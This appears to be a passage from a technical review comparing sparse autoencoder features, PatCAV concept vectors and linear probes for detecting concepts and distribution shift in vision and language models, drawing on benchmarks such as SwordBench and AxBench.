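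They also provide one of the more direct tests of whether SAEs help. On the news topics, a different scoring method had an average AUROC of 0.912 with SAE features and 0.753 with raw activations. However, the raw version recorded only which 32 numbers in each activation were largest and discarded their values. Mahalanobis distance keeps much more of the information. The test therefore shows that SAE features work better after this kind of simplification, but it doesn't show that they contain a stronger signal.

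The feature names helped explain the detector's mistakes. When business news was the permitted topic, the technology articles the detector most confidently accepted were mostly about company earnings and markets. Their active features had names such as "terms related to acquisitions and financial transactions". An operator reading these names could reasonably conclude that the articles really were about business.

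### Fixed k, cost and narrow training data

Oh and colleagues prefer a fixed k because an unfamiliar image might otherwise weakly activate many features and blur the pattern they want to measure. Suresh and colleagues treat those extra features as evidence of shift. Karmacharya and colleagues, who use a fixed k themselves, acknowledge that it may be too rigid, since some images need more features than others. With a fixed k, a plain black frame from a broken camera gets as many features as a crowded street, so the detector has to rely on which features are active and how strongly.

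The amount of computation depends mainly on how many layers the detector uses. Oh and colleagues trained their SAE in about 17 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Karmacharya and colleagues train a separate SAE for every layer and say the computation could be an obstacle for very large models. Retraining the classifier changes its activations, so the operator would normally have to retrain the SAEs and recompute the class averages.

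An SAE also learns to reconstruct the activations of its own training data, and may represent other data poorly. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained SAEs on ImageNet and then fitted linear classifiers to the codes. With the vision network DINOv2, using the codes instead of the original activations raised accuracy on ImageNet from 83.2% to 83.8%, but lowered it from 75.2% to 66.3% on the paintings and cartoons of ImageNet-R. Accuracy rose on three other shifted datasets. With ResNet, it fell on all four shifted datasets.

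A sparse autoencoder can lose information about unfamiliar images without harming detection, provided that the detector measures the loss. The score used by Suresh and colleagues includes the reconstruction error, which grows when the features describe an activation badly. SAID uses only the codes, so it may miss a shift that changes the activations but barely changes the codes, even if the reconstruction error rises.

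This could matter most for directions in which ordinary activations vary little. Kamoi and Kobayashi found such directions especially useful for detection, but SAE training puts little weight on reconstructing them accurately, because they contribute little to the squared error. Monitoring the reconstruction error alongside SAID's score would be an easy safeguard, since the trained SAE already includes the decoder needed to compute that error.

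## PatCAV and sparse autoencoder directions compared on the same tasks

SAID and similar detectors compare whole SAE codes, but an SAE can also supply a single direction, which works just like a CAV. The argument for using one is that SAEs separate concepts that are mixed together in the activations, so their directions should detect a concept better than PatCAV does. This relies on four claims:

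1. SAE features separate mixed concepts.
2. A single direction built from those features keeps them separate.
3. A less mixed direction is better at detecting its concept.
4. The advantage survives when the data change.

The published comparisons partly support the first two claims and mostly contradict the other two.

### Turning features into a direction

The simplest method applies PatCAV to the sparse autoencoder's codes. It takes the average code of examples with the concept, subtracts the average code of examples without it, and passes the difference through the decoder.

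In the earlier SAE example, the noisy photograph at (3.6, 1.8) had a 2 for the feature with direction (1, 0) and a 2.5 for the feature with direction (0.6, 0.8). Suppose its clean copy at (3, 1) has 2.3 and 1.2 for the same features. The decoder turns the difference between the codes into

−0.3 × (1, 0) + 1.3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.48, 1.04)

The activation really moved by (0.6, 0.8), so this direction is about 12 degrees off.

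The discrepancy comes from reconstruction error. Every activation equals its reconstruction plus an error e, and averaging over the two groups gives

D(z̄₊ − z̄₋) = (μ₊ − μ₋) − (ē₊ − ē₋)

The first term on the right is PatCAV, so this recipe returns PatCAV minus the part of the difference that the SAE did not reconstruct. The decoder adds the separated features back together, so there is no reason to expect the result to be less mixed than PatCAV.

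Another recipe is a sparse probe, which is a logistic regression fitted to the codes with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero. To get back to activation space, one can pass the weights w through the decoder or the encoder. For features that are active, the code is Ea, so the probe's score is

w · (Ea) = (Eᵀw) · a

The encoder version reproduces this score, while the decoder version adds up the changes in activation that the features represent. This is the same distinction as the one between filters and patterns, which Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) use in *Steering LLMs?* to argue that the decoder's directions, rather than the encoder's, represent the concepts.

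A stricter method keeps only a few features. One version, S&PTopK, picks 16, refits a logistic regression on those alone and passes the regression's weights through the encoder. The strictest version uses a single feature.

None of these directions can reproduce the TopK step, because a dot product has no cut-off. Some of the SAE's separation may therefore be lost even when the features are clean.

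### Detection on faces and skin lesions

*SwordBench* compares 16 ways of finding a concept direction, including PatCAV and several SAE recipes. It takes the final image representation, a vector of 768 numbers, from three vision transformers (CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP) without retraining them. Each direction comes from up to 500 examples with the concept and 500 without. The SAEs have 24,576 features, of which 64 are active at once, and were trained on a large general collection of captioned images.

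The table gives average AUROCs for 39 CelebA attributes and for four concepts in a 2018 version of the ISIC skin-lesion images: dark corners, hair, gel bubbles and rulers.

| Direction | CelebA: DINOv2 | CelebA: CLIP | CelebA: SigLIP | ISIC: DINOv2 | ISIC: CLIP | ISIC: SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| PatCAV | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
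| Best SAE direction | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

On all three networks, the best SAE direction beats PatCAV by 0.01 or 0.02 but loses to the SVM. The comparison with PatCAV slightly favors the SAE, since the bottom row shows the best of several SAE recipes, chosen after seeing the results. The best recipe is S&PTopK on DINOv2 and the sparse probe on the other two networks.

Both of those recipes also train a classifier, which PatCAV does not. To see what the SAE itself contributes, we can hold the fitting method fixed. These are averages over the three networks:

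| Fitting method | CelebA, activations | CelebA, through the SAE | ISIC, activations | ISIC, through the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

Using the SAE never helps on these tasks. The SAE method's small lead over PatCAV comes from fitting a classifier, and that classifier does better without the SAE.

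The formula above suggests that using a difference of mean codes should lower performance most where the SAE reconstructs badly, and the Waterbirds results fit this. The DINOv2 SAE captures about 70% of the variance in those images, and the AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.86 for land backgrounds and from 0.84 to 0.76 for water backgrounds. The CLIP SAE captures about 89%, and the AUROCs fall by at most 0.01. SAEs trained on birds or skin lesions might therefore do better than these general ones.

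The ISIC figures are uncertain because they average only four concepts. *SwordBench* tests whether the sparse probe differs from two nonlinear classifiers, and every p-value on ISIC is 0.125. That is the smallest p-value the test can produce with four pairs, so no difference on ISIC could have been significant. On CelebA, the sparse probe is clearly worse than both classifiers.

In ISIC, the correlation between rulers and malignancy reverses between the training and test images. Rulers appear in 81% of malignant training images and 31% of benign ones, but in 8% of malignant test images and 86% of benign ones. The correlations for the other three concepts also reverse. A "ruler" direction that includes some of the "malignant" direction should therefore do badly on the test images, and one that includes less of it should do better. The SVM does do better than PatCAV, but the best SAE direction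 is barely ahead of PatCAV.

### Less mixing doesn't mean better detection

*SwordBench* measures mixing for each concept as the highest cosine similarity between its direction and that of any other concept, so lower scores are better. The table lists this score alongside AUROC on CelebA.

| Direction | CLIP similarity | CLIP AUROC | SigLIP similarity | SigLIP AUROC | DINOv2 similarity | DINOv2 AUROC |
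|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatCAV | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Difference of mean codes | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| S&PTopK | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Linear SVM | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.88 |

The difference of mean codes gives directions as mixed as PatCAV's, as we expected from the formula. S&PTopK gives much cleaner directions on CLIP and SigLIP, so SAE features can keep concepts apart if only a few are selected. But it detects concepts less well than PatCAV on those networks, and better only on DINOv2, where its directions are the most mixed. The SVM achieves both low similarity and high AUROC without an SAE.

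A direction that mixes concepts can help detection. The "male" part of CelebA's "mustache" vector lowers the scores of most faces without a mustache. Removing that part makes the vector represent mustaches more purely, but may well make it worse at detecting them in CelebA.

The benchmark also measures how much each detector depends on other concepts. It removes another concept's direction from the activations, measures the AUROC again, and reports the lowest ratio of new to old AUROC. On CLIP, the average is 0.87 for PatCAV, 0.92 for S&PTopK and 0.94 for the SVM. On DINOv2, S&PTopK averages 0.79, below PatCAV's 0.82. SAE directions seem to depend less on other concepts than PatCAV's do only when the SAE is good.

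### Detection of known corruptions

The ImageNet-C results look much better for everyone. This table gives F1 on a test with equal numbers of clean and corrupted images.

| Direction | Shot noise: CLIP | Shot noise: DINOv2 | Shot noise: SigLIP | Glass blur: CLIP | Glass blur: DINOv2 | Glass blur: SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PatCAV | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
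| Difference of mean codes | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| S&PTopK | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Principal component | 0.99 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The appendix of *SwordBench* is inconsistent about which corruptions these are, since its text lists shot noise and Gaussian noise but every results table lists shot noise and glass blur. The tables are probably right, because the second corruption's direction is not close to any of the others. That makes sense for a blur, whereas a Gaussian noise direction should be close to the shot noise direction.

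These scores are weak evidence of how well the directions detect unfamiliar data, because the researchers chose the corruption in advance, fitted each direction on clean–corrupted pairs, and tested it on the same corruption. The last row of the table suggests that this test is easy. On CLIP and SigLIP, a principal component separates clean from corrupted images almost perfectly, although it is just the direction in which the activations vary most, and finding it involves no attempt to tell the two apart. The corruption must therefore be one of the largest sources of variation in the set, which makes the test too easy to rank PatCAV and SAE directions.

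Watermarks are a harder test and provide the benchmark's best evidence for SAE directions. The table gives F1 on SigLIP for the "church" watermark, where PatCAV's threshold for goldfish worked poorly for other classes.

| Direction | Fitted on goldfish only | Fitted on all ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| PatCAV | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Difference of mean codes | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| AurA | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| AurA on SAE features | 0.98 | 0.96 |
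| S&PTopK | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Linear SVM | 0.93 | 0.97 |

AurA treats each number in the activation separately, drops those that don't rise with the concept, and weights the rest by how well they separate the two groups. Applying it to SAE features instead of raw activations raises F1 from 0.62 to 0.98 when the examples are all goldfish. A few SAE features may well respond to little besides the watermark, and a direction built from them would have a similar clean score for every class. This result covers only one watermark on one network, though, and on the CelebA attributes the same combination has a lower AUROC than PatCAV on two of the three networks.

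### Removing a concept is a different task

Much of *SwordBench* concerns removal, where the goal is to delete a concept from an activation without disturbing anything else. For a direction v of length 1, it replaces a with

a − (v · a)v

It then measures "collateral damage", the accuracy a classifier loses on images that never had the concept. On CelebA, where the classifier predicts the label "male", removing a PatCAV lowers accuracy on these images by 15.3 percentage points with DINOv2, 17.6 with CLIP and 11.3 with SigLIP. Removing an SVM vector lowers it by at most 0.3 points. S&PTopK causes about as little damage as the SVM, while the difference of mean codes causes about as much as PatCAV.

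We would expect this damage from vectors that include much of the "male" direction, as the "mustache" vector does. An alarm uses only the score and does not change the activation, so these 15 points of damage are no reason to avoid PatCAV for detection.

The ranking changes when the question is how well removal repairs a damaged image. The benchmark measures this with

(clean accuracy − accuracy after removal) / (clean accuracy − accuracy with the concept)

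A score of 0 means a full repair and 1 means no improvement. For the two watermarks on SigLIP, PatCAV scores 0.11 and 0.19, and the SVM scores 0.39 and 0.69. PatCAV's lower scores fit its purpose of estimating the change a concept causes.

For shot noise and glass blur on the same network, PatCAV scores 0.96 and 0.91, so removing its directions repairs almost nothing, even though they detect the two corruptions almost perfectly. A corruption can be easy to detect along one direction while doing most of its harm along others.

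### Probes on codes, and a test with shifted text

Turning an SAE into one direction discards the TopK cut-off, so using the codes themselves would test the features more fairly. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) did this for language models. They collected 113 yes/no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline made the front page, and fitted logistic regressions to the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the two answers. They compared these with other methods, including logistic regression on the raw activations, nearest neighbours and small neural networks.

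They tested whether adding SAE probes to the ordinary methods would improve results. For each task, they chose the method that scored best on validation data, then measured it on test data. They chose SAE probes on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including the probes slightly lowered the average test AUROC. Including them also didn't help on average when there were very few examples or very unequal groups. With wrong labels, which make the validation data unreliable, they compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression and again found no advantage.

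Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes under covariate shift on eight tasks. They translated the text in three tasks, altered names or substituted cartoon characters in another three, and used deliberately difficult examples in the two tasks on grammar and logical entailment. They fitted the probes on ordinary text and tested them on 300 shifted examples per task. Logistic regression on the activations generally performed better on the shifted examples than the SAE probe.

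One feature helps to explain why, because it responded to the English phrase "living room" rather than to the idea of a living room. It detected sentences containing the phrase with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after translation into French. When the researchers tried the phrase in 15 languages, the feature responded most strongly to English and not at all to French.

The researchers also tested whether the probes relied on irrelevant features. They had a language model rank eight features by relevance, then dropped the lowest-ranked ones. On two tasks, cutting the eight features to one raised the AUROC on shifted text by 0.02 and 0.05. These gains were much smaller than the drops caused by the shift, so the main problem was that the relevant features didn't generalize to the shifted text.

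This experiment tests whether a concept detector still works after a shift, not whether it can detect the shift, and the two goals can conflict. A "living room" feature that doesn't activate on French text is a poor detector of living rooms, but a shift detector like SAID could use its inactivity, along with that of other English-only features, as a signal. The result is therefore evidence against using a few SAE features as a robust concept direction, but not against using SAE codes to detect unfamiliar data.

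### Choosing a feature by name

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared single SAE features with fitted directions on 500 concepts in two language models in *AxBench*. They took the concepts from the SAEs' published feature descriptions, so every concept should have had a matching feature. To fit the directions, they generated 144 short texts per concept, half of which contained the concept. The test included texts that used related words in a different sense. The table gives the average AUROC.

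| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 |
| Logistic regression | 0.940 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 |
| Word counts | 0.914 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 |

Most of the gap between the SAE feature and the difference of means comes from using descriptions to choose the feature. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled texts instead, the AUROC rose to 0.917, which closes about 90% of the gap. Even then, the SAE feature did no better than a classifier that counts words. Many of these concepts are probably easy to recognise from keywords, so the benchmark may be less informative about abstract ones.

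The difference of means and logistic regression perform almost equally well here, unlike on CelebA. The ranking of the methods also stayed much the same when the researchers added 3,600 texts without the concept, which reduced the share of texts containing it to about 1%. That share is closer to what a monitoring system would process.

Kantamneni and colleagues also found features whose descriptions did not match what they detected. One feature recognised places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, although its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another separated headlines from Barack Obama's presidency from other headlines with an AUROC of 0.78, but was described as responding to strings of numbers. An operator who searched the descriptions for "Italy" would miss the first feature, and would be wrong to trust an alarm based on the description of the second.

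### Cleaning a concept vector with an SAE

An SAE might improve PatCAV rather than replace it. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) encode each activation with an SAE, keep the features whose averages differ most between the two groups, and set the rest to zero. They decode the result, add back the original reconstruction error, and fit an ordinary concept vector to these cleaned activations.

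Deleting features whose averages are nearly equal in both groups should change a difference of means little, because those features mostly cancel out. The remaining benefit is less random error when examples are scarce.

Zhao and colleagues measured steering, meaning how often adding the vector changed a model's answers in the intended way, on six behaviours such as sycophancy and refusal. They tried four numbers of features and emphasised the best one for each behaviour. Averaging their results for Llama-3.1-8B over the six behaviours gives a less favourable picture:

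| Features kept | Difference of means | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 19.7% | 17.3% |
| 1,000 | 23.3% | 13.7% |
| 2,000 | 21.7% | 14.0% |
| 5,000 | 19.0% | 16.3% |
| 10,000 | 23.0% | 12.3% |

Cleaning helped the difference of means at three of the four settings and hurt the linear probe at all four. Each behaviour had only 50 test prompts, so a gain of two percentage points amounts to one prompt. Cleaning may be worth trying on a detector with few examples, but these results don't show that it would improve detection.

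In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen argued that Wu and colleagues' benchmark had underestimated SAEs because of poor feature descriptions. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic, and named each feature after the tag its activity best predicted. Steering with these features came close to the benchmark's figure for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but fell short of prompting the model.

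Part of the improvement may come from easier concepts, since prompting also scored higher with the new names. The reply is about steering too, so it doesn't change the detection results. But in both the steering and detection results, SAE features work much better when someone matches them to concepts using labelled data, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

### What each method needs

| | PatCAV | SVM or logistic regression | SAE direction |
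|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Examples with and without each concept | The same, and more of them help | None for training, but labels greatly improve the choice of features |
| Other data | None | None | A large unlabelled collection |
| Time per direction | Under 0.1 seconds | About a second | From under a second to 26 seconds, after training the SAE |
| Adding a concept | Fit one more vector | Fit one more vector | Depends on whether the SAE has learned suitable features |
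| Name | Chosen in advance | Chosen in advance | Assigned afterwards, and sometimes wrong |

The times are from the Waterbirds experiments in *SwordBench* and exclude the time spent computing the activations. They also exclude SAE training, for which the researchers tried 54 combinations of settings.

Labels are often cheaper than expected, for text as well as for corruptions. Wu and colleagues spent less than $0.00006 per text example on a language model, so 144 examples cost under a cent. SAEs make more sense when nobody can list the concepts in advance, or when a trained SAE for the network already exists.

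Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features can also reveal something the operator had not thought to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that the best feature for recognising AI-written text responded mainly to full stops. The AI-written texts in the dataset usually ended with a full stop, while the human texts usually ended with a space. They could also reach this conclusion by applying an ordinary logistic regression to millions of words and seeing where it scored highest. The SAE was more convenient because public tools already list what its features respond to.

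### The missing test on unseen shifts

Neither *SwordBench* nor the language-model studies compare how well PatCAV and SAE directions detect a shift that was not used to fit them. *SwordBench* could add this comparison with little extra work, because it already has directions for several corruptions. One would fit a shot-noise direction with each method, set each direction's threshold on clean images, and test it on fog, motion blur and photographs of unfamiliar classes.

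SAE directions may do worse than PatCAV on related corruptions. On DINOv2, the similarity between the shot-noise direction and its nearest neighbour is 0.96 for PatCAV and 0.72 for the sparse probe. For glass blur, the figures are 0.63 and 0.48. Lower similarity scores better on the benchmark because each direction is more specific to its own corruption, but an alarm for unforeseen faults works better when a noise direction also responds to other kinds of noise. These similarities compare fitted directions with each other, not with the changes the corruptions cause, so they are only weak evidence of how the test would come out.

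For changes unrelated to any fitted corruption, the source of the direction hardly matters, because any single direction misses a change at right angles to it. An SAE is more useful if the operator keeps the whole code and the reconstruction error. In *SwordBench*, the DINOv2 SAE leaves 16% of the variance unexplained for clean images and 24% for their corrupted copies, while the CLIP SAE leaves 8% and 13%. The benchmark reports the same CLIP figures for watermarked images, which may be a copying mistake. If the figures are right, the reconstruction error rises under corruption, and measuring it requires no labelled corrupted images. A direction built from the decoder discards the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so it cannot capture this error.
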